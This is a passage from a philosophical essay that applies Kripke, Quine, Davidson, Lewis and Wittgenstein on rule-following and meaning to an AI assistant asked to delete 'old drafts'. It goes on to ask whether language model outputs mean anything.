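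Dispositions also include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose a man always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function, and 28 is correct.

Jared Warren has tried to solve this by counting only how a speaker responds in normal situations, when she is not drunk, exhausted or ill. If she means addition, the share of her answers that differ from the sum should shrink towards zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a speaker who always gives the sum in such situations might still mean one of the rival functions and be making mistakes. To exclude this, Warren would have to say that in normal situations she means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

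This reply sets a very high standard, because it asks for an account that would convince someone who takes the rival functions seriously. But the problem of error also affects ordinary instructions. A tired user might glance at a list of file names and approve deleting the only copy of a file that she would have kept if she had opened it. She is disposed to respond in both ways, and only one of them agrees with reading A. It seems right to go by what she would say when attentive and informed, but someone has to decide what she needs to be informed about, and that choice can already assume a view of what she wanted.

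### Is addition simply the better hypothesis?

Another response is that addition is simpler than quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Kripke and Wright that the woman doesn't answer 125 by inferring the simplest explanation of her past sums. They say she just knows what she means, and that an account based on simplicity makes this knowledge hard to understand.

The philosopher David Lewis gave simplicity a different role. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike. Quus is "worse by a disjunction", since it treats small numbers one way and large numbers another. On a common reading of Lewis, naturalness helps determine what a word means, so when a word's use fits two meanings equally well, the word has the more natural one, whether or not the speaker has ever thought about it.

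Boghossian doubts that a notion of naturalness designed for physical properties also applies to mathematical functions. Others object that Lewis lets the structure of the world settle what a speaker means and gives her no part in it. A defender could reply that a speaker can know what she means without consulting whatever fixes that meaning. This reasonably answers the worry about self-knowledge, but it doesn't explain why her statements about what she means should carry special authority.

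Lewis's proposal won't help much with the drafts, even if it rules out quus. "A later version has superseded it" and "nobody has touched it for a year" are both ordinary criteria for sorting files, and neither changes at an arbitrary point. Most disputes about instructions are between readings like these.

### Meaning as a basic fact

Perhaps meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of a person, which nobody can explain in terms of behaviour, feelings or anything else. Kripke called this view desperate because it leaves the state mysterious. He also couldn't see how a finite state of mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

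Colin McGinn replied that Kripke had never shown that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. John McDowell questioned the idea that a state of mind needs an interpretation. In his view, someone who understands "add two" already has a thought with that content, and only 1002 accords with it after 1000. The sceptic starts by treating this understanding as if it were a row of meaningless marks. McDowell can cite in support Wittgenstein's remark that grasping a rule isn't always interpreting it.

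This may not explain how a rule guides anyone. Boghossian argued that to apply a rule, a person has to infer what it requires in the case before her. Inferring itself involves following a rule, so she would need another inference to do it, and so on without end. Alexander Miller answers that someone trained in a practice applies its rules without any such step.

In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg (2020) objects that McDowell's account doesn't suit the pupil, who is still learning and has no rule in mind to apply. She thinks the ability to go on with a series comes before any grasp of rules and helps to explain that grasp. On her view, the pupil who writes 1004 goes wrong in a more basic way, because this step doesn't fit what he did before. A sceptic will ask why 1002 fits better. Ginsborg holds that this kind of fit doesn't depend on any rule.

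The view that meaning is a basic, special kind of fact is hard to refute. On this view, a user can have meant A even if nobody can say what makes that true. But the view doesn't help a hearer, such as an assistant that has seen twenty folders, find out what she meant.

### Gaps that show in action and gaps that don't

Some rival readings agree on everything people do or would do, while others agree only on the cases so far. Comparing Quine's argument with Kripke's suggests this distinction, though neither philosopher proposes it. It matters more for instructions than either philosopher's conclusion.

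| Rival readings | Where they agree | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary and shifted schemes for files a, b and c | Every possible case | Nowhere in action |
| Addition and quus with a limit of 57 | Sums of smaller numbers | 68 + 57 |
| Addition and quus with a limit beyond human reach | Every sum a person could do | Sums too long for a person |
| Readings A and B of "old drafts" | The first twenty folders | Folder 21 |

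*Concept Alignment* (2024) uses Quine's rabbit example to raise the question of whether an AI system's words mean what ours do. This is a fair question about reference, but users have more reason to worry about readings that can differ over what they would object to. Quine's rival translation manuals can't differ in this way. If a user would object to a deletion, both manuals have to fit her objection, so an assistant can't go wrong by relying on one rather than the other.

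Readings A and B give different results for folder 21, where a wrong choice destroys the only copy of a text. So an assistant that doesn't know which reading the user meant can do harm even if that question has an answer, whereas it may do no harm if there is no answer to which manual is correct.

The problem is worse if the user has no settled view about sole copies. Both readings then fit everything she is disposed to say, but they require different actions. Deleting the file wouldn't go against anything she meant, but she could easily regret it.

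No person's behaviour could distinguish addition from the version of quus with a limit beyond human reach. But a computer can add numbers far longer than anyone could read, so machines can act in cases where the people who instruct them have no dispositions of their own.

### What carries over to a learned model

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They compare the text a model learned from to the woman's past sums, since it is finite and many rules fit it. Testing the model on new examples helps less than it might seem to, because the test set is also finite, and infinitely many rules fit the training text and the test set together.

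Curve fitting gives a simple example. Suppose the data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x passes through all of them, and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the product is zero at each point. At x = 4, however, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, describes Kripke's problem in much the same way, as choosing one curve to fit a set of data.

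Training does result in such a choice. The finished model gives an output, or a probability distribution over outputs, for every text short enough for it to process. How it extends its training examples to new cases depends partly on the network's design and the training procedure, an influence researchers call inductive bias. This bias does for a model roughly what Lewis wanted naturalness to do for a speaker, since it favours one continuation when the examples fit several equally well. But it explains only what the model will do. If the bias favoured B, the assistant would delete the sole copy, but that would not make deletion what the user asked for.

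Barman and colleagues also report that the accuracy of several models at addition collapses on numbers longer than those in their training, and they connect this with the difference between plus and quus. The collapse is good evidence about how these models behave, but it doesn't bear on whether past use can fix a rule. A person who makes mistakes in very long sums may still mean addition, like the man who forgets to carry. And Kripke's sceptic would be no more satisfied if a model got every sum right.

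*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) claims that nobody can give a machine an unambiguous rule, because any statement of a rule is open to several interpretations. Sign-posts are also open to several interpretations, yet people still find their way by them. A machine won't necessarily act on a deviant reading just because one exists. Showing that it will would require evidence about the particular machine and rule.

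Such evidence bears on ordinary doubt about induction, which is doubt about whether past cases are a good guide to new ones. For example, we can ask whether an assistant that sorted twenty folders correctly will sort the next one correctly. More tests can make us more confident, and we can open folder 21 to find out. The rule-following problem is instead about what "correctly" means here. Barman and colleagues likewise separate Kripke's argument from general scepticism about induction, because his argument concerns how use could fix meaning.

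The difference would remain even if a developer could run the assistant on every folder that will ever exist and record what it deleted. She would have no inductive doubt left about its behaviour, but the record wouldn't show what the user meant, and she would need to know that to tell whether the assistant had carried out the instruction.

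## How could agreement in action ground shared meaning?

Some philosophers have looked for the basis of shared meaning in how people respond to each other and to the things around them, rather than in one party's behaviour alone. They disagree about what keeps people using words in the same way, but none of them thinks that sharing meaning requires knowing everything a speaker intends.

### Agreement in judgements

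In section 240 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule. He thinks language depends on this lack of dispute. An imagined critic then asks whether human agreement decides what is true and false. Wittgenstein answers in section 241 that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life" rather than in opinions. By a form of life he means, roughly, the activities, training and natural reactions that people share and in which their words have a use.

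In section 242, Wittgenstein adds that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. He compares this with measuring, which requires fairly constant results. If two people agreed on how to use a ruler but kept getting wildly different lengths for the same table, we wouldn't call what they were doing measuring. Agreement in results doesn't decide how long the table is, though, since people still have to measure it to find out.

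Suppose everyone in an office accepts that an "old" draft is one superseded by a later version. If they then disagreed about nearly every file, the definition wouldn't help them work together. They have to agree about most files, though not all. They don't need to know what their colleagues have in mind, because common training and habits lead them to classify most files the same way.

This describes what people need in order to have a language, but it doesn't explain why one answer is correct. If agreement doesn't make 1002 the right number after 1000, a sceptic will ask what does. Wittgenstein may have thought that no further explanation was needed. Kripke found a more definite answer in Wittgenstein's remarks.

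### Kripke's community

Kripke granted the sceptic that nothing about the woman, considered on her own, makes it true that she means addition by "plus". He asked instead when people are entitled to say that she does, and what purpose saying so serves. She may say that she means addition if she feels confident that she can answer new sums correctly, but other people can correct her. They will say that she means addition as long as her answers mostly agree with theirs and they can explain the exceptions as slips. If she began answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57, they would stop saying so.

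Saying this about people is useful because we rely on them. A customer expects her grocer to add up the bill as she would, and she expresses that trust when she says he can add. She doesn't have to know what goes through his mind, only that he keeps giving answers that she and others accept. Kripke's account also allows for a difference between seeming right and being right, since a speaker can be sure of an answer that everyone else rejects.

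But a whole community might be wrong. Suppose everyone in a village forgets to carry, so they answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Nobody corrects anybody, and each villager counts the others as meaning addition. We want to say that they are all making the same mistake. Kripke can agree, because he denied that the correct answer is by definition the one the community gives. But he must then explain why their word "plus" stands for addition rather than for the function they actually compute. If he appealed to what they are all disposed to say, he would face the problem of error again, for the whole village instead of one speaker.

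A defender can reply that the villagers could discover the mistake by their own standards, because they also use numbers in other ways. If they put two piles of nineteen marbles together and counted them, they would get 38. This reply works for any mistake that another of their practices would expose. But if every check they could make agreed with the mistake, no villager would ever have grounds to call it a mistake.

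For the drafts, the files themselves provide a further check. If an office's search tool hid some later versions, everyone might agree that a certain draft was the only copy, but they would be wrong because later versions were on the disk.

### Quine's matching standards of similarity

People could not correct each other as Kripke describes unless they mostly found the same ways of going on natural. Quine came to think that natural selection explains why they do. *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony* (Kemp, 2017) traces how he reached this view. From 1965 on, Quine made clear that by "stimulation" he meant the firing of someone's sensory receptors. No two people have the same receptors, so strictly speaking no two share a stimulus meaning for "Rabbit", even though people reliably agree when a rabbit runs past.

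Quine's solution was that people can group events in the same way even if their nerves respond differently. Suppose two claps of thunder produce similar neural events in one person, and also produce similar neural events in another, though the first person's neural events may be quite unlike the second's. If other pairs of events give the same result, this is evidence that the two people share standards of perceptual similarity. Quine (2016), in *Preestablished Harmony*, a reply he wrote in 1995, called this a "preestablished intersubjective harmony" of such standards. He took the name from Leibniz, who thought God had arranged for separate things to stay coordinated. Quine attributed the harmony to evolution. Human beings have similar needs and live in the same surroundings, so they have evolved to notice a rabbit coming into view rather than a random patch of sky.

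The harmony extends to speech, because people hear different utterances of "rain" as the same word. A child groups both the sounds and the weather much as her parents do, so she can learn the word from them without finding out what idea they attach to it.

It is less clear how much of language this explains. As Kemp points out, the harmony may not extend beyond obvious things such as thunder and rabbits, and it doesn't automatically cover grammar. People didn't evolve a standard for when a draft is old. Two people with equally good eyesight may sort files differently because one wants to free up space and the other is afraid of losing work. Quine's explanation also doesn't cover machines, which didn't evolve by natural selection, though training on what people write might give them similar standards.

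### Davidson's interpreter

The American philosopher Donald Davidson adapted Quine's thought experiment by giving the linguist a different task, which he called radical interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Quine's linguist pairs a speaker's sentences with sentences of his own language, whereas Davidson's interpreter works out what would make the speaker's sentences true. If people accept "Gavagai!" whenever they can see a rabbit and not otherwise, the interpreter concludes that the sentence is true when a rabbit is in view.

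Which sentences people accept depends both on what they mean by them and on what they believe. Suppose the user points to a file that she edited this morning and says, "That draft is old." If she means that a later version has superseded it, she may well be right. If she means that nobody has touched it for a year, she is mistaken about when it was last edited. To decide what she means, the assistant needs some idea of what she believes, but its main evidence of her beliefs is what she says.

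Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, the policy of interpreting a speaker as largely consistent and largely right about the world. The interpreter assumes that the speaker believes what she herself would believe in the speaker's position, especially about things in plain view. If the date is on the screen, the user probably knows that she edited the file today, so charity favours reading A. The interpreter can still conclude that the speaker is wrong about something if what she knows about the speaker makes that more reasonable.

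Davidson held that charity is a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness, because if someone's behaviour showed too little consistency, there would be nothing to interpret. *Charity Goes Deep* (2025) also treats the principle as compulsory, and turns to the work of Stanley Cavell, a philosopher known for his reading of Wittgenstein, for an explanation.

Davidson later described two speakers and the thing they both respond to as the corners of a triangle, and philosophers call this idea triangulation. When one person says "rabbit", light from the rabbit has reached her eyes and set off her nerves, and we might ask which stage of this process her word is about. A second person who responds to the same rabbit helps to answer this, because the rabbit is what the two have in common. Kemp reports that Quine rejected the suggestion, partly because he wanted to explain how people come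 to refer to objects rather than assume that they do. He also pointed out that "It's cold" has no object like a rabbit to serve as the common cause. The first reason is fair given Quine's project, but an interpreter who only wants to know what someone is talking about can still look to the object they both respond to.

Davidson also faced a general version of the problem with the first twenty folders. His interpreter of German will say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is equally correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that these statements have to hold as laws, which also cover situations that never arise. If snow were not white, the German sentence would be false, even if grass were still green. Similarly, the interpreter has to ask which files the user would call old if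 the superseded files and the untouched files were not the same ones, and she can't learn that from the first twenty folders.

The strongest objection to Davidson is that charity can create the appearance of agreement. An interpreter who assumes that a speaker thinks as she does will conclude that they mostly agree, even if they don't. If an assistant's training had taught it to value free space above all else, charity might lead it to suppose that the user wants untouched files deleted. Knowing more about the user would correct this, but the request is often the assistant's first contact with her.

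Davidson accepted that several interpretations may fit a speaker equally well, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works for Quine's proxy functions, but not for readings A and B, which require different actions.

Davidson also thought that speakers can communicate without shared conventions. If a hearer can work out what someone intends a word to mean on a particular occasion, the word has that meaning, even if nobody else uses it that way. For example, if a user types "drafts" when she means "duplicates" and the hearer can work this out, "drafts" means "duplicates" on that occasion. The hearer still has to recognise an intention, but only the speaker's intention about what her words mean, and the hearer infers it by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right.

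### Lewis's conventions

A user who asks for the same job every week and doesn't check the results needs to know in advance how the assistant will take her words, so working out each remark afresh serves her poorly. David Lewis gave an account of this kind of reliance in his 1969 book *Convention*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates his starting point with two friends who want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. Either restaurant will do, as long as they both go to the same one. Lewis called this a coordination problem.

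A convention is a regularity that people keep to because each expects the others to keep to it, where another would have served. In full, a regularity R in how a group acts in some recurring situation is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone keeps to R;
2. everyone expects everyone else to keep to R;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
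4. if all but one keep to R, everyone wants the last person to do so too; and
5. there is another regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would want the last person to keep to if all the others did.

All this must also be common knowledge in the group. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

David Lewis applied his account of convention to language through signalling games. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, explain these games with the story of Paul Revere, who had to prepare defences against British troops in the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church could see how the troops were coming, and would hang one lantern in the belfry if they came by land and two if they came by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had used it.

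The simplest such game has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Suppose the user knows whether she wants each file deleted or kept, with the two equally likely, and labels it red or green. The assistant sees only the label, then deletes or keeps the file. Both score 1 if the act matches what she wants and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the average score for each combination of policies.

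| User's policy | Assistant deletes red, keeps green | Assistant deletes green, keeps red | Assistant ignores labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red for delete, green for keep | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Green for delete, red for keep | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Same label on every file | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If both use red for delete, the assistant acts correctly in each state, and the average score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. If it ignores the labels and always deletes, it is right only when she wants the file deleted, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Once they share a code, either would lower the score by changing policy alone, so each has a reason to continue, even though the colours themselves are no reason to prefer one code over the other.

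The two parties could also get stuck. If she puts the same label on every file and the assistant always deletes, neither can improve the score by changing alone. Something other than the payoffs has to get them to a code. They could agree on one explicitly, but people could not have started language that way. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea of speechless elders meeting to agree to call a cow a cow. Lewis answered that people try whatever stands out to them, sometimes succeed by luck, and then follow the precedent. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that a code doesn't need to stand out. In his models, policies that score above average become more common in a population, and for some signalling games the population almost always ends up with a shared code, though which code it gets depends on chance.

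Once there is a code, the receiver can act on it without knowing much about the sender's thoughts. *Convention for One* (2026) gives an example in which the sender and receiver are the same person. Kate sometimes takes a pill in the middle of the night and can't remember in the morning whether she did, so she starts tipping the bottle over after taking one. In the morning, she doesn't have to recall what she was thinking in the night, as long as she remembers the code. In Lewis's account, expectations about what people do with signals replace detailed knowledge of their intentions.

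Tyler Burge found Lewis's definition too demanding. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Because they know of no alternative, their language fails Lewis's test, but it still seems conventional. Lepore and Stone object that signalling games are too crude to distinguish a statement from an order. "There's a bug on your back!" and "Swat the bug!" suit the same occasion and call for the same response, yet they differ in meaning. Lewis thought the difference would show in how each sentence is built from words that also occur in other sentences. The difference hardly matters for the red labels, since the assistant deletes the right files whether red means "I want this gone" or "delete this".

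A more serious problem is that precedents fit more than one pattern. If one player has always made the same move, the other may expect her to go on making it, or to make it until Friday and then switch. This is the same problem as that of addition and quus. The economist Robert Sugden argued that people can learn to coordinate only if they already share standards about which patterns to extend. If he is right, Lewis's conventions depend on the kind of agreement that Wittgenstein described.

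The game with labels avoids this problem because the user decides about each file herself before she labels it. If she says "Delete the old drafts" instead, the assistant has to sort the files, and it gets a perfect score on the first twenty folders whichever reading it follows.

### Five conditions of agreement

Together, these accounts suggest that agreement in action must meet five conditions to ground shared meaning. None of the philosophers proposed this list or its wording.

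| Condition | Main source | In the drafts example |
|---|---|---|
| Same sorting: both parties find the same things similar and group them alike | Quine, *Preestablished Harmony* | Both treat "Letter 1" and "Letter 2" as versions of one document |
| Shared causes: both parties' words answer to the same objects and events in a common world | Davidson's work on triangulation | Both respond to the files now in the folder, not to an outdated list of them |
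| Same continuation: both parties extend a word or rule alike to cases that neither has met | Wittgenstein, *Philosophical Investigations* | Both count the only copy in folder 21 as a file to keep, or both count it as one to delete |
| Mutual expectation: each party expects the other to use the words so, and expects to be expected to | Lewis, *Convention* | The user relies on the assistant to go by A, and it expects her to rely on that |
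| Mutual correction: each party can notice the other's deviation and put it right, and the correction lasts | Kripke, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* | She can say "No, keep that", it can query a file she calls old by mistake, and neither repeats the error |

Mutual expectation is closest to its source, since it restates part of Lewis's definition. Quine used matching standards to explain why people agree, and making them a condition of sharing meaning goes further than that. Kripke described people correcting a speaker, but the requirement that corrections last is an addition. Without that requirement, the assistant could meet the condition by apologising for deleting the only copy in folder 21, even if it then deleted another only copy in folder 22. The user would have noticed the difference between them, but it would remain.

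Same sorting does not guarantee same continuation. Two people may agree about every file they have seen and still disagree about an unfamiliar one, as the example of A and B shows. Shared causes help answer the objection that a whole community might be wrong. If the truth of what people say depends on the files on the disk, then a draft can have a later version even though everyone believes it is the only copy.

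Mutual expectation is the hardest of the five conditions to defend as a requirement. Honeybees tell each other where to find nectar by dancing, and Lepore and Stone note that their signals may match because the bees inherit them, with no expectations involved. But people can change how they use a word like "old" more easily than bees can change their code, so each person needs some reason to count on the other to use it the same way. Davidson would add that a hearer can understand a single improvised word without such an expectation. The condition therefore seems more important for instructions that people give repeatedly, or leave someone to carry out unsupervised, than for a single remark.

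The five conditions are better understood as standards for agreement than as a refutation of Kripke's sceptic, who can still describe rival rules that differ only in cases beyond the parties' reach. They describe the kind of agreement people rely on when they take each other to mean the same thing. Parties can meet them to different degrees, and for some words but not others.

### Wittgenstein's remarks applied to AI

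In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, Perez Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) use Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to suggest ways of making AI systems behave as people want. In one example, someone tells a machine to store oranges as efficiently as possible, and it squeezes them to fit more in. The developer can forbid squeezing, but nobody can list every exception in advance, and people may also interpret each new clause differently. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya argue that people usually follow instructions in similar ways because they share psychological, social and cultural influences, including similar training.

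They therefore want developers to show a system how different people carry out the same command in different settings, and to give it information about those people. They also propose letting the system act and having trainers say only whether the result was satisfactory. Finally, they suggest building separate systems for people with different backgrounds.

They make a good case that better wording alone won't settle how to apply an instruction, and that examples of people following it can supply some of what the wording leaves out. They don't establish that their proposed training would work. They point out that some successful AI safety methods already resemble their proposals, but they report no test of whether information about trainers' psychology or culture improves the results. The kind of feedback they describe also can't distinguish between interpretations that give the same result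 in every case the trainers grade.

They contrast people, who adapt rules to circumstances, with machines, which they think can't reassess a new situation unless someone has supplied guidelines for it. This describes a handwritten program better than a learned model, which has trained on a great deal of text in which people adapt their words to circumstances. A model may still adapt words differently from its users, which experiments would have to test. The two philosophers also define alignment as agreement in performance and deliberately exclude what a machine has in mind. Even if their methods succeeded, a further argument would be needed to show that the machine and its users meant the same thing.

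They concede that their methods can't settle how a rule applies in a situation nobody foresaw, and they say that no standard then exists for calling an application wrong. That seems right if the user has no settled view about sole copies. It is too strong if she would object as soon as she saw the file, because her readiness to object gives the assistant a standard it can fail to meet.

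## Does a language model have to mean anything for meaning to be shared?

After tidying a user's folder, an assistant may report, "I deleted three old drafts." Philosophers disagree about whether a language model means anything by such a sentence. The user, however, is concerned with whether the assistant tracks what *her* words mean. It does so if its actions depend on her meaning, so that it would have deleted other files if she had meant something else and given some sign of it. A model might do this without meaning anything by its own words.

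The best-known case for doubting that language models mean anything is a story about an octopus, published in 2020 by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

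Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned only from two people's messages can't help when one of them asks how to fend off a bear with sticks. Today's models have learned from text that includes plenty about bears and sticks, and they give sensible advice about both, so the story doesn't predict their answers well. But sensible advice doesn't show that the word "bear" in a model's output has anything to do with bears.

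### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the sceptical view with a short argument:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have these attitudes.
3. So the sentences that language models produce have no literal meaning.

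Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat the sentence was about, even though the setting favoured the other kind.

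They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and different communities use the same ones differently. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so the speaker's intention has to settle which variety of English she is using. She doesn't need to think about this, because it is enough that a thought about a car leads her to say "boot".

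According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, people read a model's output as if a competent speaker had produced it, which gives the output "ersatz meaning." Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. Readers assume that "bat" stands for the animal, since the answer would otherwise be obviously false. They can learn something true even though, on this account, there is no fact about whether the word stood for the animal or the sports equipment.

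### Can words have meaning without an intention behind them?

Sita's case shows that an intention can override the setting, but the setting may still settle the meaning when there is no intention. A railway station's computer may put together "The train to Leeds will leave from platform 4" from recorded words. Nobody intended that particular sentence, but it seems wrong to say it has no meaning until a passenger pretends it does.

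Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the engineers intended the system to make announcements in English. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a similar suggestion about language models. It denies that a model's names are linked to human chains of communication, but argues that the model's outputs can still be true or false, and looks to design intentions to explain how. The comparison is imperfect because the station's engineers decided what each recording was for, and a model's developers don't do this for each word.

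Human speakers don't always seem to have a definite intention either. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, suggests that people sometimes keep a conversation going by saying whatever usually comes next, and may not know whether they intended to express a particular content. He contrasts this with a Czech and a German who share a prison cell in São Paulo, barely know each other's language or Portuguese, and have to plan something together. They can't rely on habit, so they have to choose each word by how the other is likely to understand it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that even habitual talk involves an implicit intention, but the less such an intention requires, the harder it is to show that a model has none.

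A more systematic reply comes from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on things outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student, texts the same sentence to a friend. He has just read it in a short article and knows nothing else about Peano. The proof was Gödel's, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history, since he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. His one substantial belief about "Peano" can't explain the connection, because it is true of Gödel.

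The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more radical example, an imaginary Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet each group was talking about the liquid on its own planet.

The words in a model's training text have histories too. People wrote "Peano" about Peano and "draft" about drafts, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to Peano and to drafts even though the model has had no contact with either. They don't claim to have proved this. Their conclusion depends on whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses, and they find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing.

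Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to a system that doesn't produce sentences. In their example, a bank's program, SmartCredit, gives Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The program's arithmetic alone doesn't determine this, since with different training data the same program might have rated people's political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever appeal to the program's history, since its designers trained it to match scores that human credit assessors had given.

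Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a speaker who borrows a word keeps its reference only if she intends to use it as others do. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. When he calls the aardvark, he isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't describe it, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it. Kripke's example shows that a speaker can change what a word refers to by deciding to, but it is less clear that she needs a further intention to keep the reference the same.

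Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that many philosophers have approached the question with theories of how thoughts are about things, when they should have used theories of how words are. He draws on Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who deal directly with the bearer of a name from people who only use information that others have gathered about it. Everyone alive today is in the second group with respect to Aristotle, but we can still talk about him. Grindrod suggests that a language model is in the same position with every name it uses.

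Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, and Grindrod considers a version of the theory without this requirement. Something other than that intention must then determine which of several things a word refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad, and that if the name referred to the most prominent one in the training text, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about a famous boxer. Grindrod mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle the reference. He admits that words such as "that" are harder to explain, because theories that don't appeal to intentions often rely on pointing or on what stands out to the people present, and a model may have no access to either.

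Grindrod's approach makes it plausible that "draft" has its ordinary meaning in a model's output. It gives less reason to think the same of "that draft", whose meaning depends on the occasion, and on this point Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case remains fairly strong.

### Could a model have the intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions, mostly on the basis of how the models work. Software first divides text into tokens, which are common strings of characters and often not whole words, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Training then adjusts the model to predict tokens. They argue that if the model has any beliefs at all, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to occur together.

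The two senses of "bat" start with the same number, but the model's processing soon separates them. Grindrod explains that a transformer, the type of network behind current models, represents each word by a list of numbers and repeatedly revises the list based on the surrounding words, so "bat" can end up with one list next to "cave" and another next to "cricket". On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, Sita has two concepts, and she means the animal because the concept of the animal led her to speak. A model in which one of two internal states leads to the word "bat" has at least something similar.

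The training task doesn't determine what a model learns in order to perform it, either. Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that models are generally too small to memorise all their training text, so they need another way to guess missing words. Grindrod describes research on what that other way might be. In one model, "king" differed from "queen" in roughly the same way as "man" from "woman", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine.

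Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that numbers can stand for anything. A network of the same design can learn from protein sequences or brain scans instead of text. They say that if the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with the same grammar but very different meanings, the model would plausibly have ended up with the same numbers.

They are right about some differences in meaning. A proxy function like the one for files a, b and c would leave the training text unchanged. But a difference that affected what people do would probably change the text. For example, if people had used "delete" to mean "copy", they probably wouldn't have written so often about regretting that they deleted something.

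Twin Earth also shows that two people's beliefs can match while their words refer to different things. So a model's words could refer to something definite even if its internal states fit several interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist point about people, so they need another reason to deny it about models.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the idea that a model is like a photocopier, and that even its new sentences can inherit their meaning from what people wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopied book is meaningful only because the machine preserves what the author wrote, and that a copy with enough errors would lose the original meaning.

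Lederman and Mahowald see a separate problem when a model introduces a new name. Suppose the assistant creates a folder, calls it "Holding-7", and uses the name in later messages. Nobody has used the name before, so it can't inherit a reference from earlier use. The problem would disappear if the model had intentions of its own. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this view allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

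An interpretationist could say that the assistant intends to delete superseded drafts if attributing that intention explains its deletions well, including what it would do in folders like number 21. Critics will say that this makes intentions too easy to have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that an intention is a particular kind of inner cause, which the assistant could lack even if the attribution explained its behavior well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) looks for evidence inside models and argues that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation.

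Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a good case that models don't produce sentences the way Sita does. But this doesn't show that models have no intentions, because the two sides disagree about what an intention is.

### What could connect a model's words with the world?

Søgaard sorts the field by distinguishing inferential from referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as how "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle". Referential semantics concerns relations between words and things in the world. He finds five views in the literature and adds his own.

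| View | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have only syntax | No | No | None |
| Models grasp relations among words | Yes | No | None |
| Models have world models | Yes | Yes | Internal structure that resembles the structure of the world |
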